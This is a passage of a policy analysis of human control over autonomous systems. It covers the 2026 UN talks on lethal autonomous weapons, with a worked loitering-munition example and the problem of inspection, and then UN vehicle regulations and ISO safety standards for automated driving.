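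The chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially doing so. The report is dated 4 September, although the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday the 5th, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

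The reversed word order remained a few days later, when the chair, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's Review Conference, described the outcome as a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. The report also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, and lists measures for doing so.

| Year | Wording | What it gave up | What it gained |
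|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Meaningful human control over individual attacks | (Article 36's starting point) | A definite object of control |
| 2019 | Human-machine interaction | "Control", and the link to each attack | Endorsement by every party |
| 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | A fixed minimum | "Control", backed by a proposed ban |
| 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The ban on weapons without it | Room for states that see control as a means of obeying the law |
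| 2026 | Control and human judgement | "Human" in front of "control" | Consensus on a full set of elements |

At the same preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. It still considered the agreed elements a solid basis and wanted negotiations on a protocol to start at once. Its delegate said that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve anything.

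Russia also welcomed the report, but repeated that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate said that human control is an important way of ensuring compliance with the law, but that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" themselves. Russia therefore accepts the word "control", which troubles Israel and the United States, but objects to anybody else specifying what the word requires. China likewise defended human control as a principle in the September debate, yet asked the group to delete limits on how long and over how wide an area a weapon may operate. A count of the states that support "human control" would put both countries on the campaigners' side.

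### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group had recommended that the Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, endorse the elements and decide the next step. Many states already supported negotiating a treaty. On the first day of the September session, Brazil had spoken for 39 parties that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Algeria had said much the same for the CCW's African members. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Halfway through the conference, it published a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

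The two campaign figures measure different things, since a state can favour a binding instrument without accepting this text as the starting point. The coalition also has an interest in a high count. But the news agency AFP also reported that a majority of states favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Under the consensus rule, the reluctant states could block an agreement without a majority.

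The conference gave neither side what it wanted. The parties extended the group's drafting work to 2028 but could not agree to open negotiations on a new protocol. They left the group to recommend whether the eventual document should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). AFP described this as opening a path towards an agreement. The Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026) was less positive in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Both descriptions are fair, since the group can now work towards an instrument, but any state that opposes a treaty can still block a recommendation to make it binding.

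### Agreement or postponement

Vague wording seems to have made agreement possible. Russia, the United States, China, Austria and Pakistan all joined consensus on a text about human control, and it is hard to imagine all five accepting a precise account of it. Ukraine's delegate defended the method on 1 September, saying that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy. But he said states should adopt it "with our eyes open", because some actors could exploit the missing definition to evade the law.

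On the other reading, the wording only hid a disagreement that will return. Suppose an army sends a drone to search an area for enemy artillery for six hours. After an hour the radio link fails, and an hour later the commander learns that refugees have moved in. Under Israel's approach, careful planning and limits set before launch could be enough. Norway would probably say the commander must still be able to act on what she has learned. The United States would ask whether intervention was feasible, and with the link down it may not have been. Sri Lanka said real-time control is required. All four could cite "control and human judgement" in support.

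The disagreement is real, but it was not hidden. Israel and Norway explained their readings in a public session, and Türkiye asked for its own to appear in the meeting's record. The chair also did not cover every dispute with a vague phrase. When neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable in the paragraph on making and transferring weapons, he removed the paragraph, which left the disagreement visible.

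The wording postponed a choice that governments could avoid as long as the text had no legal force. Türkiye could accept "must" in a report by declaring that it created no new duty. In a binding protocol, the same declaration would be a reservation, which other parties could contest. The states that want a treaty want the wording to add to existing law, or at least to settle how that law applies to these weapons, while Russia and Israel say existing law is sufficient. The group now has until 2028 to recommend whether its document should be legally binding, and it can hardly do that without returning to the question of what control requires.

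## Whether the 2026 weapons text can be applied and checked

The text that the experts adopted in September 2026 is not binding, but an army could start applying it now, and a hypothetical mission shows how much it specifies. A commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. She programs it to search a 5 km by 5 km square for enemy air-defence radars for 20 minutes, and to make one attack. Nobody approves the particular radar it picks. Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radars in much this way since the 1990s.

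### Which weapons the definition covers

Under paragraph 25 of the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and some technology "operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS required a "functionally integrated" combination, and its main sentence did not mention loss of life.

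In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new wording leaves the scope unsettled. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The old phrase, "functionally integrated", kept the station out of the definition, but the new one could cover it because the station and the battery operate together. In a network of sensors and weapons, the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that strikes it may change with the circumstances, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon system. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms that delegations understand differently.

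Sari also worries that "capable of", read literally, might cover a component merely because it could contribute to an attack, and that states might then owe a legal review of equipment that is not a weapon. This worry is probably overstated, because the paragraph attributes the capability to the combination as a whole. A more serious problem is that "operating together" is loose. If a reconnaissance aircraft supplies the munition's first search area, the aircraft may be part of the weapon system on that mission but not on the next. A reviewer cannot examine a system whose parts keep changing.

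According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on the record hours before the adoption that he understood the paragraph to depend only on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. On that reading, a munition designed to destroy unattended radars counts if it could also kill a radar's crew.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. Giving the machine a category to choose from does not exclude a weapon from the definition. The commander in the example gave her munition a category, air-defence radars, so the definition covers it. If she had identified the three radars of one battery and told the munition to hit any of them, the mission would by implication fall outside the definition. The munition would be identical in both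 cases, so an official would need to see the mission file to decide whether the text applied, which is odd for a definition based on capability.

### What happened to the control measures

The table follows each measure from the December draft to the latest point at which the chair or a delegation described it in public.

| December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Türkiye counted this paragraph among those containing "must" just before the adoption |
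| Limits on target types, duration and area | Still in the chair's proposals on 1 September |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing from those proposals; Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it back |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Became paragraph 36(d) |
| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Still under discussion on 1 September |
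| Use only against military objects | Gone by the July draft |
| Testing and training, so that people understand the weapon | Became a requirement that people can understand its use and effects |
| Legal reviews, which states "should" conduct | Became paragraph 37, with "must" |

Some of these changes make little practical difference. "Must" is stronger than "should", but Türkiye reads it as adding nothing to a state's existing duties. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered less ambiguous. But if the munition moves its search pattern 300 metres to avoid a storm, an inspector could not tell from either word whether a person should have approved the change.

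The change to the clause about understanding is more important. The chair explained that it is hard to ensure that somebody understands a weapon, so the text should require only that people be able to understand it. The tracing condition also requires only this ability, so a commander who never read the manual might satisfy both.

The July draft had also required a weapon to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. According to a United Nations transcript, one usefully suggested that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement that the law demands. It also wanted the word "realistic" restored to the description of the simulations used for testing. That would be worth doing, because a munition that finds radars reliably on an empty test range may perform much worse near a town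 full of transmitters.

States also disagreed about whether all the measures are required. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said on 1 September that every autonomous weapon requires all of them, even if the details vary. Canada said that they are neither existing obligations nor cumulative ones. On Canada's reading, an army could defend a munition that nobody can recall by pointing to its small search area. Bangladesh complained that phrases like "can limit" might turn safeguards into options, and the ICRC acknowledged that two of the measures required only that a user be able to do something. For those two, an inspector would check, for example, whether the munition has an area setting, but not whether the commander used it.

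Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### What the mission file can show

Suppose an inspector may read everything the army recorded about the radar mission. The next table applies the measures as worded in the December draft, including the limit on engagements.

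| Measure | What the inspector could check | What the commander has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | The radar signatures loaded into the munition | Whether a radar with that signature might be civilian, and what stands beside it |
| Area | The coordinates of the square and the flight log | Whether 25 km² is small enough, given who lives there |
| Duration | The launch time and the timer setting | How much could change on the ground in 20 minutes |
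| Engagements | The number of munitions launched and attacks made | Whether destroying a radar justifies the expected harm |
| Mission parameters | A log showing the settings before launch and at impact | Whether a change is significant |
| Deactivation | Tests of the abort command and the self-destruct timer | Whether to abort |
| Training | Course records and examination results | Whether she knows enough about this munition in this place |

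The left-hand side of this table is encouraging. An inspector who found the munition 2 km outside its square, or still flying after 25 minutes, could report a breach of the mission's own limits without knowing anything about military tactics. But she could not judge whether those limits were tight enough because, as the ICRC pointed out, the measures set no maximum for the area or the time. Multiplying area by time gives a rough way to compare missions. The radar mission covers 25 km² for a third of an hour, or about 8 km²-hours. A munition that searches a 50 km by 50 km square for six hours comes to 15,000 km²-hours, 1,800 times as much. Both missions have a defined area and duration, and the draft gives no figure that would allow one and rule out the other.

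The limit on engagements also has a loophole. A munition that destroys itself when it attacks can only attack once, so limiting each munition to one engagement doesn't restrict the army, which can still launch many of them. If each has a 2% chance of hitting the wrong object and the errors are independent, launching 40 instead of one raises the chance of at least one wrong strike from 2% to about 55%. The December draft put this limit under "the scale of the operation", so the sensible reading is that it applies to all 40 together, but a future text should make that explicit.

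The area limit also depends on the munition being able to determine its own position. At 150 km/h it can fly 50 km in 20 minutes, ten times the width of its square. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the coordinates in the file show only the area the commander intended, and the inspector would need to see how the munition behaved in tests with the signal blocked.

The December wording on deactivation allowed a self-destruct mechanism to substitute for human intervention. It said states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it contains a self-destruct or similar mechanism. A munition with a timer that destroys it after 20 minutes would comply with that clause, even though the commander may have no way to call off the attack if an ambulance stops beside the radar in the fifth minute.

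The anticipated effects need the most judgement. A staff officer could record the average expected deaths in the mission file, but that figure could be useless for the decision because armies do not place radars at random. If 10,000 people live in the square and the warhead kills anyone within 20 metres, a strike at a random point would kill half a person on average. A strike on a radar on a bare hill might endanger only its crew, while a strike on one behind a block of flats could endanger dozens of residents. The inspector can reasonably demand evidence that somebody looked at the places where a radar was likely to be.

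### Limits in place of tracking, a chain of command in place of tracing

The tracking condition would require the munition to respond to the ambulance, because the ambulance's arrival is a reason against the attack. The measures restrict where, when and against what the munition can act, so that it can do less damage if it fails to respond, but none of them requires it to respond. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recommend a similar approach for any machine that lacks moral control of its own.

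The limits do make the munition's behavior reflect some human reasons. The commander may have drawn the edge of the square where she did because a village begins there, and the munition acts in line with that reason by staying inside. But the limits reflect only the facts at launch. That is good enough for a reason that doesn't change, such as the position of the village. When a reason can change, the time limit determines how out of date the commander's information may become, so 20 minutes is a much better substitute for tracking than six hours. A regulator who adopts this substitute accepts less than the theory requires, but an inspector can check it.

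The December draft had a "responsible chain of command and control" instead of the tracing condition, with a human assessing the legal obligations. It also said that states should provide understandable interfaces and train personnel in the weapon's capabilities and limitations. Stop Killer Robots welcomed these measures in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but insisted that accountability is only possible with meaningful human control over the weapon.

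A chain of command guarantees that somebody is in charge, but not that any one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. In the radar mission, an engineer might know that a certain civilian radar confuses the seeker, an intelligence officer might know that there is one in the square, and the commander who signs the order might know neither, even if all three have complete training records. Conn (2025) describes how an error in one component of a weapon, or in an external network that feeds it, can cause errors in others. If "operating together" makes a whole network of sensors part of the weapon system, investigators will have more connections to trace and more people who can blame somebody else.

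An army could fix part of this with little effort by naming one officer for each mission who has passed a test on the munition's known failures and has authority to refuse the launch. The inspector could then check the file for that officer's name.

### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions in August. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

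The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing. Besides civilians, the weapons might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, like the column in Sparrow's example. The ICRC also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. Targets are restricted to objectives that are military by nature because other objectives can stop being military. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back on its normal route by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military objective.

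Both additions would make an inspector's work easier, since she could read each target profile before launch and reject any that described a person or a bus. The radar munition would pass because its profile describes a radar, even though the strike might kill the crew. Borderline cases would still be disputed. An airport radar that also guides fighter aircraft is a military objective because of its use, so the restriction would protect it from this munition even where the law allowed an attack.

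The ICRC acknowledged that these proposals go beyond existing humanitarian law, so it will be hard to persuade governments that consider existing law sufficient. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the final week, also favoured a ban on targeting people, but accepted that it could wait for treaty negotiations.

### Different rules for different weapons

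Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules would deal with the missing thresholds in another way. The rules build on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale of human control. At the top, a person deliberates about each target before any attack. Further down, a person chooses from a list the machine has drawn up, approves a target it has selected, or has a limited time to veto one. At the bottom, the machine selects and attacks targets with nobody involved.

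Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the levels near the top by default, but states could agree on exceptions for particular kinds of weapon and mission. The person is there to stop the weapon when it malfunctions, to be accountable for the attack, and to ensure that a moral agent decides whether to use force. An exception is easier to justify where these roles matter less. Air defence against missiles is an obvious candidate for the veto level, because its targets are objects and a delay could kill the people it protects.

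The radar munition ranks lowest on Sharkey's scale because nobody can veto its choice of target. Under the default rule, the commander could not launch it. States that wanted to permit it would have to write an exception, which might restrict it to military radars, an area of up to 25 km² and no more than 20 minutes, and require a working abort command. Those figures would be as arbitrary as a speed limit, but an inspector could check compliance with them.

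This reverses the burden in the 2026 text, under which an army decides for itself how much control the context requires. The reversal is also the main obstacle, because a government that refused fixed thresholds in Geneva would not readily accept a rule that forbids its weapons until other states agree to an exception. The rules would also need frequent revision as the weapons changed, and the CCW's members have struggled for thirteen years to agree on one text.

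### Who would do the checking

For now, each state checks its own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A review can stop an unlawful weapon before anybody buys it. Reviews are also well timed, because armed forces specify during procurement how people and machines should interact. UNODA (2026) attributes this finding to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI in its summary of a briefing at the talks.

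But a review of the radar munition would cover its design and expected uses, not the square that a commander draws two years later. The reviewers could approve the munition only for certain kinds of mission, such as attacks on military radars away from towns, but the commander's superiors would have to enforce that condition. A software update may also turn a reviewed weapon into a different one. The December draft called on states to review modifications that significantly affect how the weapon selects targets. The easiest test for an inspector would be whether the version used was the one the lawyers reviewed. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots called for the requirements in this part of the draft to become binding.

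The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in the version of 25 January 2023, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Sari (2026) still cites that version in a working paper on target selection. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, will stop or ask an operator. This requirement resembles the Geneva measures and, like them, contains no figures.

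Some weapons do not need this review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden attacks. Weapons intended only to engage targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected are also exempt. The distinction that the chair drew on the last day in Geneva therefore also affects which weapons need US review. A munition that searches for any air-defence radar would probably need senior approval, while one restricted to the three radars of a chosen battery might not. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

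Senior review has an advantage over the Geneva text because a programme cannot normally proceed without the approval of identifiable people. But those people work for the department that wants the weapon. Congress provides some outside scrutiny, since a law passed in 2024 requires the Pentagon to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Foreign governments and the people living under the munition's flight path have no equivalent way to scrutinise these decisions.

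No international body inspects autonomous weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to declared sites, where they can take samples and count containers. A drone's autonomy is mostly in its software, and two drones that look the same may differ completely in what they do without a person. An inspector would need the code, the test results and the mission files, which an enemy could also use to work out how to defeat the weapon. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

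After a suspected violation, the state that fired the weapon would usually investigate itself. The December draft required effective internal mechanisms for such investigations. On 3 September, the chair said he had cut a paragraph on accountability to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. Ziegler reported that the November conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, so an inspectorate is unlikely soon.

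States could compare their judgements without releasing their files. During the September session, UNIDIR ran four workshops in which delegates applied humanitarian law to fictional but realistic missions. If governments published their answers to the same set of missions, with the area, time and number of civilians specified, outsiders could see which governments would launch a munition into a 25 km² area containing 10,000 people, and which would still launch it if the area were 2,500 km².

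## Human control in vehicle regulations and safety standards

Vehicle regulation, unlike the weapons talks, has inspectors. In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car model, and an approval authority can refuse to grant it. Most of the rules come from a UN body in Geneva, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29. Its regulations bind the countries that apply them under a 1958 agreement, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada take part through a separate 1998 agreement. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this agreement produces only templates, which each country may adopt or ignore.

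### Who must notice and who must respond

Regulators and engineers describe automated driving using the levels defined in J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International. The levels differ in who must notice when something goes wrong and who must respond.

| Level | What the system does | Who must notice a hazard? | Who must act if the system cannot cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
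| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | System | The person in the driver's seat, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | System | System |

The biggest change for the driver comes between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car can steer well for hours and then fail to detect a barrier without warning, so its driver has to watch the road constantly. The Xiaomi SU7 was a level 2 car. At level 3, the driver may look away but must stay ready to take over, and must react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even without being prompted.

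A level describes the role the manufacturer designed the system for, not how well it drives. Two cars with identical sensors could be at levels 2 and 3 because one manufacturer requires the driver to watch the road and the other doesn't. A regulator who looked only at the level would let manufacturers decide how much to ask of drivers. The UN regulations therefore add duties for each kind of system.

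### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function that steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h. Drivers can use the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While the system is active, it must drive "instead of the driver" and manage all situations, including its own failures.

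The car must keep checking that the driver could take over. If she unfastens her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second, the car must issue a transition demand, which is a request to take back the driving. It must also detect at least two signs in every 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. If it doesn't, it warns her, and after 15 seconds of warnings it must issue a transition demand. These checks can establish that she is awake and in her seat, but not that she knows what is happening on the road, which she doesn't have to know at level 3.

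The car must also issue a demand for the driver to take over when it approaches the limits of what it can handle. If the limit is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before getting there. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings count as unplanned events, and the demand must come as soon as the car detects them. Any screen on which the driver was watching a film must switch off when the demand is issued. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

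At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and its sensors may not recognise a closed lane from that far away. The ten-second rule works because the car must keep driving during the countdown, and must brake or swerve in an emergency. Regulation 157 did not apply to the SU7, which was a level 2 car in a country outside the 1958 agreement. If it had applied, the car would have had to deal with the barrier itself while it waited for the driver to take over, and her safety would not have depended on what she could do in a few seconds.

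The car must also carry a data recorder to show the interactions between system and driver. It logs each time the system switches on or off, each transition demand and the reason for it, and each emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre. Times need only be accurate to within a second, but the log must preserve the order of events. After a crash, an investigator could establish whether the system or the human was driving and whether the system had issued a transition demand, but could not tell from this log whether the demand should have come sooner, because that depends on what the car's sensors had detected.

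### A formula for a car that cuts in

Regulation 157 requires an active system to avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This is an open standard, and people could argue for years about what was preventable. For one common danger, a slower car moving into the lane ahead, the regulation has a precise rule as well. It uses the time to collision, meaning the time until the two cars would touch if neither changed speed. The system must avoid a crash if:

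time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the relative speed in metres per second, and the result is in seconds. The formula assumes that the automated car takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 0.35v metres during the reaction time and by another v²/12 metres while the car brakes to match the other car's speed. Dividing the total by v gives the time on the right-hand side.

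If the automated car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster than the one cutting in, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. A collision would breach the rule if the gap were 15 metres but not if it were 10 metres, although the car would still have to brake in the second case. At twice the relative speed, the threshold rises to about 2.02 seconds and the gap to 40 metres.

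The starting point also matters. The time counts from when the other car's front tyre is 30 cm inside the lane, and the rule applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised a similar clause in draft EU rules, calling the 30 cm arbitrary and arguing that the clause misses common dangerous situations, such as a car cutting in so close that only swerving, not braking, would help. The objection is fair, but any precise rule needs a starting point, and Regulation 157 keeps the general duty for cases the formula misses.

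The regulation also turns the phrase "competent and careful human driver" into numbers. As *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes it, this imaginary driver first lifts her foot from the accelerator, slowing the car at 0.4 m/s². She then brakes increasingly hard until the car is slowing at 7.59 m/s², a little under 0.6 seconds after she starts to brake. Testers can simulate her in a given situation and compare the result with the automated car's. The paper ran its scenarios with four simulated drivers, two of them from Regulation 157, to show that changes in how testers set up a scenario affect different drivers differently. A regulator using this benchmark therefore has to specify the scenarios as well as the driver.

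The cut-in rule is a limited test of tracking with a threshold for passing. Inspectors can change just the size of the gap and see whether the car responds as it should. But the rule covers a situation in which hardly anyone disagrees about the reasons, because the other driver's life plainly matters more than the passenger's hurry.

### Hands and eyes

Level 2 driver assistance has its own rules in UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the system never replaces her (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). The car must therefore check whether she is supervising now, whereas Regulation 157 requires a check on whether she could take over. It does so by monitoring her hands, her eyes or both. It must warn her after about five seconds with her hands off the wheel or her eyes off the road, and further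 time limits set how quickly the warnings escalate. If she still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop.

According to the regulation's introduction, this monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else therefore passes. The introduction also states that drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better. Yet the regulation relies on the driver's attention, which the car cannot directly measure, to make up for the system's weaknesses. For example, traffic rules vary so much between countries that a system may not always comply with them, and the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this".

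The regulators worded each requirement to show how firmly they meant it. They used "the system shall" for requirements that the car must always meet, such as giving the driver a way to override it, and "the system shall aim to" for those that circumstances may prevent it from meeting. Avoiding a collision is an "aim to" requirement, so a crash does not by itself prove a breach. They used "the system shall be designed to" for requirements, such as keeping the driver engaged, that an inspector can check more easily by examining the design than by testing the car. This drafting technique is useful because inspectors can tell from the wording what kind of evidence to look for.

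Regulation 171 settles part of the problem of a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. A system that suggests manoeuvres for the driver to confirm may not propose crossing a lane marking that drivers are not permitted to cross, however long the car has been stuck. When the driver starts the manoeuvre herself, the system assists her without ensuring that she obeys traffic law. The policymaker's reason therefore limits what the system may suggest, while the driver can act on her own reason and is responsible for doing so. Where the law lets drivers cross the marking to pass a slow cyclist, as Britain's Highway Code does, the same clause would seem to let the system propose crossing it.

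In January 2026 a WP.29 working party endorsed rules that permit previously restricted driver-assistance features, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by ETSC, a European road-safety organisation. ETSC called the resulting "Level 2++" technology risky. Supervising a car becomes harder as the car becomes more capable, for the reason stated in Regulation 171. Amendments to both regulations were on WP.29's agenda for June 2026, according to the Council of the EU, so an inspector has to check which version applied when a model was approved.

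### How many drivers would cope

Regulation 171 also requires the system's actions to remain "controllable" for the driver, even when the system fails. The manufacturer must allow for the driver's likely reaction time, but the general clause on controllability does not specify how likely the driver must be to avoid harm. ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems, does give percentages for controllability.

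Under ISO 26262, engineers imagine a fault in a particular situation, such as the steering motor pulling to one side on a motorway. They rate how severe the injuries could be (S0 to S3), how often cars are in that situation (E0 to E4), and how well the driver or other people could avoid harm (C0 to C3). The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. Level D demands the most rigorous design and testing. For the most severe injuries and the most common situations, the result depends entirely on controllability:

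| Class | Share of people who can usually avoid harm | Level required for S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C0: controllable in general | Practically everyone | None |
| C1: simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2: normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

The standard lists every combination in a table, but when no rating is zero, adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while a lower total requires only ordinary quality management. For random hardware faults, the usual target at level D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation, which is ten times stricter than the level C target of one in 10 million.

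A manufacturer that assumes drivers can correct a fault can therefore apply less demanding safety requirements to its product. That is reasonable when drivers can cope, since engineers should spend most effort on the faults that nobody can correct. But it gives the manufacturer a reason to be optimistic about what drivers can do. If a driver fails to correct a fault that 90% of drivers supposedly could, she may end up in a moral crumple zone that the engineers' rating helped to create. The rating also has to change with automation. A driver who is allowed to watch a film cannot correct a sudden swerve, so a fault rated C2 in an ordinary car may be C3 in a level 3 car.

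Manufacturers can test drivers to support a controllability rating. If a share p of all drivers would cope with the fault, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all cope is pⁿ. If p were 85%, the chance that 20 out of 20 drivers cope would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. Since this is below 5%, a test in which all 20 succeed supports a controllability of at least 85% at the 95% confidence level.

The guidance in ISO 26262 accepts 20 successes in 20 driver tests as a rationale for class C2, which requires that at least 90% of drivers can avoid harm. That result does not establish 90% with 95% confidence, because if exactly 90% of drivers could avoid harm, all 20 would still succeed about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Showing 90% at that confidence level requires 29 drivers without a failure, or 46 if one fails. Showing 99% requires 299 without a failure.

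The shortcut is stricter than it looks. A design that exactly 90% of drivers can cope with would pass only about one time in eight, and almost 97% of drivers would have to cope for a design to have an even chance of passing. The choice of drivers is a bigger weakness. The calculation assumes a random sample of the people who will drive the car, facing the fault unprepared. The statistics would be the same for twenty of the company's own employees who know they are in a safety test, but the evidence would be much weaker. An approval authority that relied on such tests should therefore check who the drivers were before considering the score.

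*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes strengthening controllability by adding two concepts, transferability and predictability. Both are relevant because, when no one is holding the wheel, the chance of avoiding harm depends on whether someone can take control in time and whether other road users can predict what the car will do.

### Hazards without a fault

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg worked as designed, but its software was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as intended but its specification or performance is inadequate. It also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver relying on an assistance system to do all the driving.

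ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to make the known hazards acceptably rare and search for unknown ones, for example by driving in unusual weather or analysing near misses. It also has to set and justify its own criteria for what is acceptable. Applying the standard would have pushed Uber to consider where people cross roads, but Uber would still have had to decide how many missed pedestrians were too many.

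### A safety case for the driverless car

The cut-in formula suits a motorway. In a city, a car may meet a child behind a parked van, a police officer waving it through a red light, or a wobbling cyclist, and nobody could write a formula for every such situation. The new UN regulation on automated driving systems takes a different approach. It covers systems at level 3 and above, on any kind of road the manufacturer has designed them for.

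WP.29 adopted the text on 24 June 2026 in two versions, UN Regulation 185 for the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 for the 1998 one. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month, but the binding version, Regulation 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The global version binds nobody until countries write it into their own law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, signatories to the 1998 agreement are expected to start that process, but they may decide against adopting the regulation and explain why.

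The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. The manufacturer demonstrates this with a safety case, a documented argument consisting of claims, reasoning and evidence. For example, the claim might be that the car handles a motorway lane closed for roadworks as safely as a careful driver would, at up to 120 km/h. The reasoning might be that the car recognises barriers from far enough away to stop, and slows down in fog because it recognises them later. The evidence would come from simulations, a test track and public roads. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, and must monitor its cars after sale and report dangerous events.

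The regulation therefore relies mainly on the safety case. Manufacturers must still measure performance, but the results serve as evidence in that case and seldom have a fixed pass mark. According to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests and "pass/fail criteria". Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, which rests on trust in the machine's performance.

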